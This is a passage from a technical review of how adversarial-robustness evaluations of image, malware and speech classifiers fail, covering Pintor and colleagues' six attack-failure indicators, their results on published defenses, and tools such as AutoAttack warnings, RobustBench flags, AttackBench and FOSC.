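The silent success indicator is 1 exactly when the attack's final point is not adversarial but an earlier one was. This can happen because PGD moves every pixel value by a fixed step, so an attack close to the boundary between two classes can cross it repeatedly. Suppose the true class leads the highest-scoring other class by 1.8 logits at the start, and by 0.7, −0.2, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2 after each of five steps. A negative lead means that the model misclassifies the image, so the attack found adversarial examples at steps 2 and 4. If the code returns the point from step 5, the evaluator counts the image as robust.

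This indicator also measures the size of the error it detects, which allows a more direct correction than the other indicators do. If it fires on 6 of 100 images, the attack had already fooled the model on 6 images that the evaluator counted as robust, so the measured robust accuracy should be 6 points lower.

Pintor and colleagues found this flaw in the PGD implementations of what they describe as the four most-used Python libraries for making adversarial examples. The affected versions were CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6, and they thought earlier versions most likely had it too. CleverHans had the flaw in its PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX versions, and ART had it in its NumPy, PyTorch and TensorFlow versions. To estimate how many people the flaw might affect, they counted the libraries' GitHub stars and found 5,600 for CleverHans, 3,100 for ART, 2,300 for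 Foolbox and 984 for Torchattacks. They concluded that researchers should re-evaluate every defense tested with these implementations once the libraries had fixed the problem.

The harm probably varies a good deal between defenses. The attack's last point is usually close to its best one when the model is smooth and the steps are small. The flaw matters most when the loss is jagged, as it often is for defenses that mask gradients, or when the steps are large.

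AutoAttack has a related problem because it returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example. This is harmless when AutoAttack runs directly on the model under evaluation, but some evaluators run it on a substitute and then test the results on the real model. Whenever the attack fails against the substitute, they test the real model on an unaltered image, although some point on the attack's path might have fooled it.

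At least one library, Torchattacks, still had the flaw in July 2026. Its documentation showed a PGD that takes 10 steps by default and returns the last image without checking whether an earlier one fooled the model. The same library's APGD does keep the best adversarial point as a separate result, so its developers already had an example of the fix. SecML, the library that Pintor and colleagues used for their experiments, also has a PGD optimizer that looks for the best solution found so far. It is less clear whether CleverHans, ART and Foolbox have fixed their PGD since 2022. An evaluator who uses one of them can check by recording the model's prediction after every step and comparing those predictions with the one for the returned image.

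Evaluators can make this repair without editing the library. Pintor and colleagues suggest wrapping the attack in a function that tracks the best point so far and returns it at the end. The wrapper can also record the attack's path, which the evaluator uses to compute the indicators.

### Incomplete optimization

An attack with too few steps, or steps that are too small, stops before it has found what it could find. Pintor and colleagues detect this by measuring how much of the attack's total progress came in its last few steps. The raw loss often goes up and down, so they first replace it with the best value reached up to each step, $\hat{L}^{(i)}$. If the loss goes 2.30, 1.40, 1.55, 1.10, the best value goes 2.30, 1.40, 1.40, 1.10. For an attack of $n$ steps, they then compute

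$$D(x) = \frac{\left|\hat{L}^{(n)} - \hat{L}^{(n-k)}\right|}{\max_i \hat{L}^{(i)} - \min_i \hat{L}^{(i)}}$$

and the indicator fires if $D(x)$ is at least $\mu$. They set $k$ to 10 steps and $\mu$ to 1%.

Suppose the best loss starts at 2.30, is 0.50 ten steps before the end, and is 0.20 at the end. The last ten steps account for 0.30 of the total fall of 2.10, so $D$ is about 14% and the indicator fires. If the best loss had been 0.205 ten steps before the end, those steps would account for only 0.005 of the 2.10, or about 0.2%, and the indicator would not fire.

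The calibration again used ten images from each of nine models. The average $D$ was 100%, 17% and 7% for three attacks that had not converged, and at most 0.28% for four other models. Pintor and colleagues disregarded the remaining two models because the unstable predictions indicator had already flagged them, and they saw no point in checking convergence when the gradients were unreliable. The 1% threshold separates the averages of the two groups, but not all the individual images. On an undefended network, $D$ averaged 0.28% with a standard deviation of 0.78%. Since $D$ cannot be negative, a standard deviation that large around so low an average means that at least one of the ten images exceeded 1%.

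The fixed ten-step window causes problems for short attacks. If an attack runs for exactly ten steps, the window covers the whole run and $D$ is 100% whenever the loss improved at all, even if all the improvement came in the first three steps. The indicator therefore rejects nearly every ten-step attack, including PGD with Torchattacks' default settings. Rejecting them is usually right, but the result follows from the formula and gives little information about the particular run. For a seven-step attack, the formula refers to a step before the attack began.

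In long runs, the same ten-step window can miss slow progress. If the loss falls at a constant rate over $n$ steps, the last ten contribute $10/n$ of the total decrease, which is 10% for 100 steps but 0.5% for 2,000. The indicator therefore does not fire on the longer attack, even though its loss is still falling. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) describes thousands of iterations as the current best practice. A window that grows with the run, such as its last tenth, would suit these attacks better.

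The indicator also misses a completely stuck attack. If the gradient is zero, the loss never changes, so there is no late progress to measure. In the calibration, a model with vanished gradients had a $D$ of exactly 0, the same as a perfectly converged attack. The indicator can also fire when nothing is wrong with the result, because it ignores whether the attack has already succeeded. The loss may keep falling long after the model starts giving the wrong answer.

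The fix is to increase the number of steps or the step size and run the attack again. Longer runs take more compute, but many of their steps may be unnecessary. Doldo and colleagues stop PGD when they detect that it has started to repeat the same points, which gives the same estimate of robustness as the full run.

### Transfer failure

Attackers who cannot compute useful gradients through a defense often remove the part that causes the problem and attack what remains. The designers of one JPEG compression defense attacked the network without the compression step, then fed the resulting images to the complete defense. Others leave out a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. An image that fools the simplified substitute may not fool the real defense.

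The indicator is 1 if the attack's result fools the substitute but not the real model. Suppose an evaluator attacks 100 images and fools the substitute on 90 of them, but the real model on only 20 of those 90. The indicator is 1 for the other 70, because the attack succeeded on the wrong target. Without the indicator, the 20% success rate against the real model might look like evidence of robustness.

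Pintor and colleagues propose this indicator as a way to measure whether an attack is adaptive, which evaluators had previously judged subjectively. It covers only some cases, because it can fire only if there is a substitute and the attack succeeds against it. It does not detect an attack that runs on the complete defense with an unsuitable loss, though such an attack is not adaptive in any useful sense either.

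The main text's definition of the indicator depends only on the returned image, while the appendix's narrower definition requires that no point on the attack's path fools the real model. Suppose the returned image fails on the real model but the image from step 30 would have fooled it. Under the main text's definition, the indicator fires and the evaluator looks for a better substitute. Under the appendix's definition, it stays at 0 and silent success fires instead, because the attack found an adversarial example and then discarded it. The appendix's definition leads to an easier repair but requires testing every point on the path against the real model.

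Fixing a true transfer failure requires a substitute and a loss that include every component of the defense. How to do this depends on the defense. For a detector, it usually means adding its score to the loss, so that the attack searches for an image that is misclassified and accepted by the detector.

### Unconstrained attack failure

An attack can have useful gradients, enough steps and the right target, and still get stuck on a flat part of the loss, where no small step improves it. If the attack fails inside the epsilon-ball, the evaluator cannot tell whether it got stuck or whether the ball contains no adversarial example. Pintor and colleagues therefore rerun the attack with no limit on the size of the change. An adversarial example now certainly exists, so the indicator is 1 if the attack still fails.

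Athalye and colleagues had already listed an unbounded attack with less than 100% success as a sign of masked gradients, although Pintor and colleagues call the underlying failure new. Pintor and colleagues add an explanation in terms of flat regions, a check on individual images and a wider procedure that includes the check.

An attack that still fails without the perturbation limit may only have been too short. Two of the original evaluations that Pintor and colleagues reproduced used 10 steps of size 0.003. Starting from the original image, such an attack can change each pixel value by at most 0.03, which is less than the epsilon of 0.031 in those evaluations, so removing the limit makes no difference. The evaluator should therefore check for incomplete optimization first.

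For the unlimited run, the main text removes only the epsilon limit, but the appendix skips the whole projection step, which also keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. Skipping it could hide a failure, because the attack may then succeed with a pixel value of 1.7 or −0.4, which no real image can have. An evaluator should therefore keep the limits on pixel values.

Like the checks for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions, this one runs on a small random sample and reports the problem if even one image fails. Pintor and colleagues use ten images. A sample that size includes at least one failure 89% of the time if the unlimited attack would fail on 20% of all images, but only 40% of the time if it would fail on 5%. The small sample matters less for missing gradients, which usually affect every image.

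### The order of the checks

The indicators work best in a particular order, because some failures make other checks meaningless. Pintor and colleagues recommend the following procedure.

1. The evaluator chooses the model, the attack, its settings and the number of images.
2. Before running the attack, the evaluator computes unavailable gradients and unstable predictions on a small random sample. If either fires on even one image, the evaluator applies BPDA or EoT.
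3. Once neither problem remains, the evaluator runs the attack on all images.
4. The evaluator checks silent success, incomplete optimization and transfer failure, makes the matching repairs and repeats the attack on the affected images.
5. If none of these has fired but the attack still fails, the evaluator runs the unconstrained attack on a small sample. If it fails on any image, the evaluator changes the loss.

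Suppose a defense rounds pixel values before classifying an image and has 90% clean accuracy. The evaluator plans to run 20-step PGD on 1,000 images. The unavailable-gradients indicator fires on all ten sample images, so the evaluator applies BPDA with the identity as the derivative. The unstable-predictions indicator does not fire. PGD then leaves 52% robust accuracy. The silent-success indicator fires on 40 images, and returning the best point for each lowers robust accuracy to 48%. The incomplete-optimization indicator fires on 300 images, and rerunning the attack on those with 200 steps lowers it to 31%. The transfer-failure indicator does not apply, because BPDA uses the real model for its predictions. The unconstrained attack succeeds on all ten sample images, so the evaluator reports 31%, still as an upper bound. Without the checks, the same PGD attack would have given an estimate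 close to 90%.

The indicators add a modest amount of computation. For 100 images and 100 steps, the main attack computes 10,000 gradients. The two early checks add 10 gradients and about 1,000 loss evaluations, and the unconstrained attack adds another 1,000 gradients. Checking for silent success and incomplete optimization takes almost no extra computation if the attack has recorded its path. The repairs can take far more computation than the checks. For instance, averaging each gradient over 100 random draws multiplies the attack's computation by about 100.

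Pintor and colleagues say the procedure works for any attack that uses gradient descent, not only for attacks on images or those that measure pixel distances. The only indicator they had to change was unstable predictions. Small distances between byte values have no meaning for a network that detects Windows malware from the bytes of a file, so they drew the neighbours in the network's embedding space, where it represents each byte as a list of numbers, and then converted them back to bytes.

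### Which repairs a program can make

A program can compute all six indicators, but fixing the failures they detect can take anything from a few lines of code to a research project. Pintor and colleagues describe their procedure as only semi-automated.

The wrapper can return the best point fully automatically, without any knowledge of the defense. Increasing the number of steps is nearly as simple, because a script can double it until the incomplete optimization indicator stops firing or the budget runs out. APGD goes further and adjusts its step size during the run.

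BPDA and EoT are standard techniques, but applying them still requires human decisions. A program can use the identity as a component's derivative if the component's input and output have the same shape, but someone has to identify the component and judge whether the approximation is good enough. With EoT, someone must choose what to average over and how many draws to use. Software can make these repairs quicker. SecML-Torch, a later toolkit by two of the same researchers, lets an evaluator add EoT, swap the loss or build a custom attack in a few lines of code, and includes tools for tracking an attack's run.

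The repairs for transfer failure and unconstrained attack failure are the hardest to automate because both require a new loss, and a good loss depends on how the defense works. Pintor and colleagues leave the automatic construction of adaptive attacks to future work.

Their group has since automated part of this task. Floris, Mura and colleagues (2023) wrote a program that tunes fast minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that fools a model instead of searching inside a fixed epsilon-ball. The program selects the loss, optimizer and step-size schedule, along with their settings, and it made the attacks more effective on several robust models. Mura et al. (2024) developed the method further. Such a search can replace a poor loss with a better one from a list of candidates, but if none of them accounts for some component of a defense, someone still has to write a suitable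 loss.

AutoAttack now also issues automatic warnings when it encounters a randomized model or zero gradients. These cover roughly the same problems as the first two indicators, but the evaluator still has to fix them.

### When no indicator fires

Even if all six indicators are zero, a stronger attack may exist. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but does not show that a program has none.

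It is easy to construct a case that all six indicators miss. Suppose a model's loss is smooth but has many local minima inside the epsilon-ball, most of which do not fool the model. PGD descends into the nearest one and stops there. The gradient is not zero at the original image, neighbouring images have almost the same loss, and no earlier point on the path was adversarial. The loss has stopped falling, the attack uses no substitute model, and with no limit on the perturbation it easily reaches another class. Every indicator is 0, yet a run from a different starting point might find an adversarial example.

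Something similar may have happened with the networks that Boenisch and colleagues trained to mask their gradients. The Boundary Attack fooled these networks on most images. But the incomplete optimization indicator probably would not have fired, because more steps did not help PGD, and neither would unconstrained attack failure, because an unbounded attack always succeeded. Unavailable gradients would have fired only if the gradients were exactly zero.

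## What the six indicators reported on published defenses

The best evidence for the six indicators comes from evaluations that researchers already knew to be wrong. Pintor and colleagues repeated the original evaluations of seven published defenses and recorded which indicators fired. Other researchers had already broken six of these defenses. Nobody had yet broken the seventh, deep neural rejection, and four of its designers also helped build the indicators.

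Pintor and colleagues ran four attacks on 100 test images per model: the original attack, which copied the settings of the defense's own evaluation; APGD-CE and APGD-DLR, the self-tuning versions of PGD from AutoAttack; and a repaired attack, which added the fixes that match the indicators. Epsilon was 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Three of the indicators (unavailable gradients, unstable predictions and unconstrained attack failure) came from only ten images per model. With 100 images, each image accounts for one percentage point of accuracy, and chance can easily move an accuracy near 50% by five points.

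| Defense | Indicators that fired on the original attack | Original attack | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients; unconstrained attack failure (10 of 10) | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Unstable predictions (10 of 10); silent success (23%); incomplete optimization (11%); unconstrained attack failure (4 of 10) | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
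| Random input transformations | Unstable predictions (10 of 10); silent success (33%); incomplete optimization (90%) | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Incomplete optimization (100%); unconstrained attack failure (3 of 10) | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Incomplete optimization (74%); transfer failure (6%); unconstrained attack failure (8 of 10) | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
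| JPEG compression, attacked through a substitute | Transfer failure (78%) | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Incomplete optimization (100%); unconstrained attack failure (10 of 10) | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

At least one indicator fired on every original evaluation, and every repaired attack cut robust accuracy to 9% or less.

Pintor and colleagues checked for false alarms on two control networks, one with no defense and one with adversarial training. They ran 100 steps of PGD with a step size of 0.03 on both. Accuracy fell to 0% on the undefended network and 48% on the adversarially trained one, and no indicator fired on either. The 48% is credible because Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, list a network from the same software library, probably the same one, at 49.25%.

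The experiment shows that the indicators can find known mistakes, but it does not measure how often they would miss new ones. Pintor and colleagues knew the answers in advance for six of the seven defenses and set two of the thresholds on these same nine models. Two controls are also too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

### Four evaluations and their repairs

Defensive distillation trains a network so that its output saturates and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero. The original evaluation on MNIST reported 95% robust accuracy. The unavailable gradients indicator fired. The unconstrained attack also failed on all ten images, because an attack without a gradient cannot make progress at any perturbation size. APGD-CE, which uses the same loss, left robust accuracy at 99%. Computing the loss from the logits reduced it to 1%, and APGD-DLR, which already uses the logits,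 reduced it to 0%.

The k-winners-take-all defense keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, which makes the loss jagged. The original evaluation triggered four of the six indicators. Correcting silent success alone, by returning the best point the attack found, would have cut the reported robust accuracy from 67% to 44%.

The repaired attack combined this fix with more steps and EoT, which averages the loss over 2,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image. Accuracy fell to 9%, but the indicator for incomplete optimization still fired on 6% of images and the one for unconstrained attack failure on 2 of 10. Pintor and colleagues concluded that more steps or a different amount of smoothing could lower accuracy further. Other results suggest they were right. *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces the RobustBench leaderboard with entries up to 2024. It lists one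 k-winners-take-all network at 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack and 7.40% under the best known attack, and cites an adaptive evaluation that reduced the accuracy of another, adversarially trained one to 0.16%. These may not be the network that Pintor and colleagues attacked, so the figures are only a rough guide to how far its accuracy could fall.

Tramèr and colleagues had already shown that the ten-step evaluation of the ensemble diversity defense was too short. Pintor and colleagues write that the transfer failure indicator fired on this defense, but their results table shows the incomplete optimization indicator firing on all 100 images and nothing under transfer failure. The table must be right, because the attack used no substitute model and Pintor and colleagues themselves attribute the problem to a lack of convergence. Raising the number of steps to 100 reduced accuracy from 48% to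 0%. Tramèr and colleagues had needed a stronger attack to reach 0%, but their epsilon was only about a third as large as that of Pintor and colleagues.

The original evaluation of JPEG compression went wrong twice. A direct attack on the complete defense raised an error, and the unavailable gradients indicator fired. The designers then left out the compression step and used DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that moves an image across the boundary between two classes. Compression often pushes such images back because they have barely crossed. Pintor and colleagues reproduced this on a network that also had a layer meant to give misleading gradients. The transfer failure indicator fired, and the defense appeared to keep 74% accuracy.

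The repair used BPDA for both the compression and the misleading layer, and changed the loss so that PGD searched for confident mistakes instead of marginal ones. The result was 1%. Pintor and colleagues write "0.01%" in their text, but the smallest possible nonzero result on 100 images is 1%, so the 0.01 in their table must be a fraction.

The transfer failure percentages are probably shares of the images that fooled the substitute, not of all 100 images. The figure for APGD-CE, for example, is 62%, but robust accuracy was only 51%. Every image that fails to fool the real model counts towards robust accuracy, so if 62% were a share of all 100 images, robust accuracy would be at least 62%.

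### When the automatic attack fails

APGD's self-tuning avoids the mistakes behind the ensemble diversity result, but the attack can still fail without any error message. Turning a Weakness into a Strength adds a detector to an ordinary network to check how much the network's decision changes around an image. The original evaluation used a version of PGD that followed the raw gradient instead of its sign, and the gradients were so small that the attack hardly moved. Restoring the sign and increasing the steps from 50 to 100 cut accuracy from 77% to 1%. APGD-CE cut it to 3%, but APGD-DLR left it at 68% because it could not get past the detector. An evaluator who had run only APGD-DLR would have overestimated the defense's accuracy by 67 points.

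APGD-DLR also performed poorly against deep neural rejection, a defense that adds an output class for suspicious inputs. The defended model gives nearly equal scores to every class when an input is unlike its training data. Pintor and colleagues found that these similar scores made the denominator of the difference-of-logits loss tiny, so the loss saturated. The model kept 20% accuracy under APGD-DLR and 2% under APGD-CE.

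Running both APGD variants and keeping the lower result would have solved these two problems. For four of the seven defenses, the lower APGD result is within two points of the repaired attack's. The gap is 12 points for random input transformations, 19 for k-winners-take-all and 50 for JPEG compression. In all three cases, either the unstable predictions or the transfer failure indicator fired on both APGD attacks, so the evaluator would have seen a warning.

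The silent success indicator also gave an odd result for random input transformations. It fired on 33% of images although robust accuracy was 32%, and on a deterministic model it can fire only on images that count as robust. The defense's randomness probably explains this, since the same image can fool the model on one random draw and not on the next.

### Malware detectors and speech recognition

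Pintor and colleagues also tested three models outside image classification. For MalConv, a network that detects Windows malware, they repeated an attack that changes a program's structure without changing what the program does. MalConv still detected 26% of 100 malicious programs. The unavailable-gradients indicator fired, the silent-success indicator fired on 12% of the programs, and the unconstrained attack failed on 3 of 10. Returning the best point found during the attack would by itself have lowered the detection rate to 14%. They recommended this fix and BPDA but reported no repaired attack.

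The evaluations of the other two models were also sound, and no indicator fired on either, though both models were easy to attack. One was a linear classifier for Android malware, whose gradient is the same everywhere. The attack reduced detection to 58% when it could add 5 objects to an app and to 0% when it could add 25. The other model recognized four spoken words, and PGD reduced its accuracy from 99% to 0%.

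### The alarm on six robust models

The results are hardest to interpret for six further image classifiers whose robustness, unlike that of most of the seven defenses, nobody had shown to be badly overstated. Five came from the RobustBench leaderboard, and the sixth, by Stutz, Hein and Schiele, came from its designers' own code. Pintor and colleagues attacked all six with APGD-CE and APGD-DLR at an epsilon of 8/255. Only the unconstrained attack failure indicator fired, but it fired on every model under both attacks.

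The table's last column gives the accuracy RobustBench listed in May 2026. Where the leaderboard has several networks from the same paper, it is unclear which one Pintor and colleagues used.

| Model | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | Unconstrained failures (CE, DLR) | Listed on RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stutz and colleagues | 90% | 90% | 10 and 10 of 10 | Not listed |
| Carmon and colleagues | 59% | 55% | 4 and 3 of 10 | 59.53% |
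| Sehwag and colleagues | 62% | 57% | 4 and 4 of 10 | 57.14% |
| Wu and colleagues | 62% | 59% | 4 and 3 of 10 | 56.17% or 60.04% |
| Ding and colleagues | 47% | 49% | 2 and 2 of 10 | 41.44% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 64% | 65% | 4 and 5 of 10 | 56.66% to 66.56% |

Pintor and colleagues conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable and that adaptive attacks would make them more trustworthy. Their concern is reasonable. APGD-DLR fooled the network of Rebuffi and colleagues on 35 of 100 images inside the epsilon-ball, but on only 5 of 10 with no limit on the perturbation size. An attack that fails on half the images without a limit may also miss adversarial examples inside a small ball.

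The indicator was also the only one of the six to detect real failures when APGD-DLR left Turning a Weakness into a Strength with 68% accuracy and deep neural rejection with 20%.

For the model of Stutz and colleagues, the alarm was probably right. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019), which introduced the method, describes a network that learns to become unsure as an image moves away from the original, so that a confidence threshold can reject altered images. During training, the target probability for the true class is

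$$\lambda + \frac{1-\lambda}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \Big(1 - \min\big(1, \|\delta\|_\infty/\epsilon\big)\Big)^{\rho},$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $\rho$ is 10. With ten classes, the target is 100% for the original image and about 41% for a change of one tenth of epsilon. At half of epsilon it is already 10.1%, almost the same as the 10% target for an even spread over all classes. The network's output is therefore nearly flat over much of the ball and beyond it. A gradient has little to follow there, which may be why the unlimited attack failed on all ten images.

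The designers' own tests also showed how hard this model is to attack. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, their best single run caused errors on 23.6% of images, while the worst case over 84 runs of seven attacks was 39.1%. The gap was much smaller for ordinary adversarial training, with 52.1% for the best single run and 56.0% for the worst case. One APGD run is therefore weak evidence about this model's robustness.

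*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) later confirmed the problem. It retrained the defense on CIFAR-10 and measured a form of robust accuracy that counts a rejected altered image as a success for the defense. A stronger attack lowered this accuracy from 43.7% to 27.7% for the kind of attack used in training, and from 38.2% to 8.8% for a kind the model had not seen. These figures are not directly comparable with Pintor and colleagues' 90%, because the networks differ and the treatment of rejected images may too, but they leave little reason to believe the 90%.

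The five RobustBench models have a much better record. The figures for Carmon, Sehwag, Wu and Ding are the same in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, which has leaderboard entries up to November 2020, and in the May 2026 list. The leaderboard reports robust accuracy under the best known attack, not just AutoAttack, and its maintainers invite researchers to submit stronger attacks. Such submissions do change the figures, and the copy of the leaderboard on Nicholas Carlini's website lists one 2021 defense at 71.28% under AutoAttack and 64.20% under the best known attack.

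Nothing comparable happened to the five defenses. In that copy, the best known accuracy equals the AutoAttack result for Carmon, Sehwag, Wu and Ding, and is 0.02 percentage points lower for the strongest network of Rebuffi and colleagues. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* used automatic search to build a new combination of attacks, which lowered the accuracy of one of the networks of Wu and colleagues from 56.17% to 56.15%.

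The leaderboard still gives only upper bounds on robust accuracy, and perhaps nobody has designed a serious adaptive attack for these networks. RobustBench's warning flag, the subject of the next section, is "unknown" for the model of Ding and colleagues. However, all five designs rely on adversarial training, which has survived many attempts to break it. RobustBench also accepts only deterministic models that generally have non-zero gradients and run no optimization loop when they classify an image, which excludes many designs that mask gradients.

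If these evaluations are roughly sound, one plausible reason the unlimited attack failed is that it did not travel far enough. Fooling a robust network requires a much larger change to the input than fooling an ordinary one, and APGD's steps, which shrink when progress slows, may have become too small before the attack got that far. Pintor and colleagues' pseudo-code for the unlimited run takes a fixed step size as an input and has no rule for attacks that set their own step size.

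The results fit this explanation fairly well. No unlimited attack failed on the adversarially trained control, but that attack was plain PGD, whose 100 steps of 0.03 add up to three times the full range from black to white. APGD's unlimited run also succeeded on all ten images for the ensemble diversity network, which has almost no robustness. Among the five leaderboard models, failures were rarest for the least robust model and most common for the most robust. With ten images per model, that ordering could be chance, but it would also be expected if the indicator partly measured robustness.

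A small experiment could test this. Running the control's PGD without a limit on ten images from each of the five models would take 5,000 gradient computations. If this attack succeeded on every image, APGD's step sizes would have caused the alarm, not a flaw in the networks' gradients. Pintor and colleagues reported neither this run nor a repaired attack for any of the six models, although repaired attacks proved the evaluations of the seven defenses wrong.

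The over-sensitive reading is therefore more likely for the five leaderboard models. An attack can search badly far from the original image and still search well nearby, where adversarial training has smoothed the loss and APGD is meant to work. This matters for the paper's broader claim that most of the evaluations it examined were flawed. The indicators fired on 14 of 18 models, counting the controls and the malware and speech models. If the five leaderboard models are not counted as flagged, the number falls to 9 of 18.

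An evaluator cannot tell from the number of failed images which kind of alarm has occurred. The unlimited APGD-DLR attack failed on 2 of 10 images for both deep neural rejection and the model of Ding and colleagues. The measured accuracy was 18 points too high for deep neural rejection, but for the Ding model the measured 49% is less than 8 points above the leaderboard figure, and part of that gap may be sampling error. When this indicator fires, an evaluator should therefore rerun the unlimited attack with larger steps before changing the loss.

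## Comparing attacks and measuring gradient masking

The six indicators examine one attack at a time. Other tools compare several attacks on the same model, or measure how badly a model masks its gradients. Some of these checks require no extra work because they come with AutoAttack, which many evaluators of image models run anyway.

### Warnings built into AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs its three gradient-based attacks and the query-based Square Attack with fixed settings, so an evaluator can apply it to an unsuitable model and still get a plausible robustness estimate. In September 2021, its developers added automatic checks for such cases, according to the release notes on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The checks print warnings but do not correct the attack.

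| What triggers the warning | Why it matters | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| The output changes when the model gets the same image again | The standard version does not average over randomness | Randomness that barely affects the few images checked |
| The outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 | The model probably returns probabilities instead of logits | Logits that the model has distorted in some other way |
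| The gradient is exactly zero for some images | Gradient-based attacks cannot move on those images | Gradients that are tiny or misleading |
| The model computes gradients while it classifies an image | The defense runs an optimization of its own, which a standard attack may handle badly | Repeated computations that use no gradients |
| The dataset has too few classes | The difference-of-logits loss needs at least three classes, and nine target classes need ten | Little, since the check only counts classes |
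| Square Attack fools images that the gradient-based attacks did not | The gradients probably misled the other attacks | Models on which Square Attack is also weak |

The warning about probabilities detects models that return probabilities instead of logits. Cross-entropy expects logits and converts them to probabilities itself, so these models' outputs are converted twice, and a ten-class model that is certain of its answer appears to give it a probability of only 23%. The attack also lacks a useful direction. When the output is almost exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the others, small changes to the image hardly alter these values, and the difference-of-logits ratio stays at its extreme value. The logits would still change, so the fix is to return them instead.

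For a randomized model, the warning recommends another version of AutoAttack, which runs only the two untargeted APGD attacks and averages each gradient over 20 random draws. This version omits Square Attack, so it provides no comparison between gradient-based and query-based attacks.

### The flag on RobustBench

Square Attack runs last, only on images where the other attacks failed. Suppose the gradient-based attacks leave 520 of 1,000 images correctly classified, and Square Attack then succeeds on 15 of those 520. The gradient-based attacks missed an adversarial example for each of those 15 images. RobustBench uses this comparison to flag leaderboard entries whose AutoAttack result may be unreliable, and its maintainers especially invite adaptive attacks on the flagged models.

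As with thermometer encoding, the black-box result shows that the white-box attacks missed some adversarial examples, but not how many. If the gradients are useless, many of the remaining 505 images may have adversarial examples too. If the gradients work and the white-box attacks only narrowly failed on a few borderline images, the true figure may be close to 50.5%. The flag is a reason to investigate further, and an adaptive attack is needed to determine which explanation is right.

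Misses are the greater problem because the flag depends on Square Attack being effective. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes classifiers with a small convolutional front end that resist gradient-based attacks even though every component is differentiable. Black-box attacks can expose one such model, but they may be weak against a randomized ensemble of them. On CIFAR-10, one ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy under full AutoAttack but only 18.2% under an adaptive attack. Comparing the gradient-based attacks with Square Attack would have been misleading because both had failed. The 90.8% accuracy was also higher than that of any model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, which is itself a reason for suspicion.

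### AttackBench and the quality of an attack's code

When we compare attacks on one model, we assume that each is a fair example of its kind. AttackBench tests this assumption by ranking attack implementations under identical conditions. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor et al., 2025) summarizes the benchmark, which covers 102 attacks on nine networks, with images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Several of the researchers behind the six indicators helped build it.

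Before AttackBench, researchers often compared attacks that had been run on different models, at different perturbation sizes and with unequal amounts of computation. AttackBench gives every attack the same models and the same query budget. A wrapper around each model counts forward passes (predictions) and backward passes (gradients), so an attack cannot gain an advantage from hidden restarts or searches for good settings. The wrapper also records the best perturbation found within the budget, even if the attack library returns a different one.

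For each attack, the benchmark draws a curve of robust accuracy against the size of the allowed perturbation. It then combines the results of all attacks on that model into a lower envelope, the lowest accuracy that any of them reached at each size. An attack's local optimality measures how close its curve comes to the envelope. With $\rho_a$ as the attack's curve, $\rho^*$ as the envelope, $\rho(0)$ as the clean accuracy and $\epsilon_{\max}$ as the largest size considered, the score can be written as

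$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}} \big(\rho(0) - \rho_a(\epsilon)\big)\,d\epsilon}{\int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}} \big(\rho(0) - \rho^*(\epsilon)\big)\,d\epsilon}.$$

An attack that never succeeds scores 0, and one that matches the envelope everywhere scores 1. In an invented example, clean accuracy is 90%. At four equally spaced perturbation sizes, the best known attacks leave accuracies of 60%, 30%, 10% and 0%, and the attack under test leaves 70%, 45%, 25% and 15%. With straight lines joining the points, the area between the clean accuracy and the curve is 167.5 for the attack under test and 215 for the envelope, so the attack scores 167.5/215, or about 0.78. Global optimality is the average of the local scores over all the models.

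Only a few attacks, including APGD, scored consistently well, but scores also depended heavily on which library implemented the attack. On CIFAR-10, APGD reached an optimality of 90.9% in the AdvLib library and 26% in ART, one of the four libraries in which Pintor and colleagues found the silent success flaw. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Silent success is unlikely to be the main cause here, because AttackBench keeps the best perturbation even if the library discards it. Using ART directly might therefore give even worse results than the 26% suggests.

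Some implementations also crashed under particular conditions or mishandled class labels. An evaluator who reports a result "under APGD" should therefore name the library and its settings.

Optimality compares an attack with the best known attack, not with the model's true robustness. If every attack in the benchmark fails against a model that masks its gradients, the envelope stays high and a useless attack can score close to 1. Adding a stronger attack lowers both the envelope and the older attacks' scores. The ranking helps an evaluator choose good attack code for ordinary differentiable networks, but a high rank on nine networks is weak evidence that the attack will work on a new defense.

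### The first-order stationarity condition

A different kind of check asks whether an attack has reached a point where the gradient offers nothing more. Yisen Wang and colleagues introduced a measure of this in 2019, the first-order stationary condition, usually called FOSC. Let $x^0$ be the original image, $x^k$ the attack's current point and $L$ a loss that the attack tries to increase. Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, and leaving aside the limits on pixel values,

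$$c(x^k) = \max_{\|x - x^0\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \langle x - x^k,\, \nabla_x L(x^k)\rangle = \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x^k)\|_1 - \langle x^k - x^0,\, \nabla_x L(x^k)\rangle .$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. The measure is how much more the attack could increase the loss inside the epsilon-ball if the loss were linear from the current point. In that case, the best attack would move each pixel value to the end of its allowed range that gives the higher loss. The first term on the right is the total gain from doing this, and the second subtracts what the attack has already gained.

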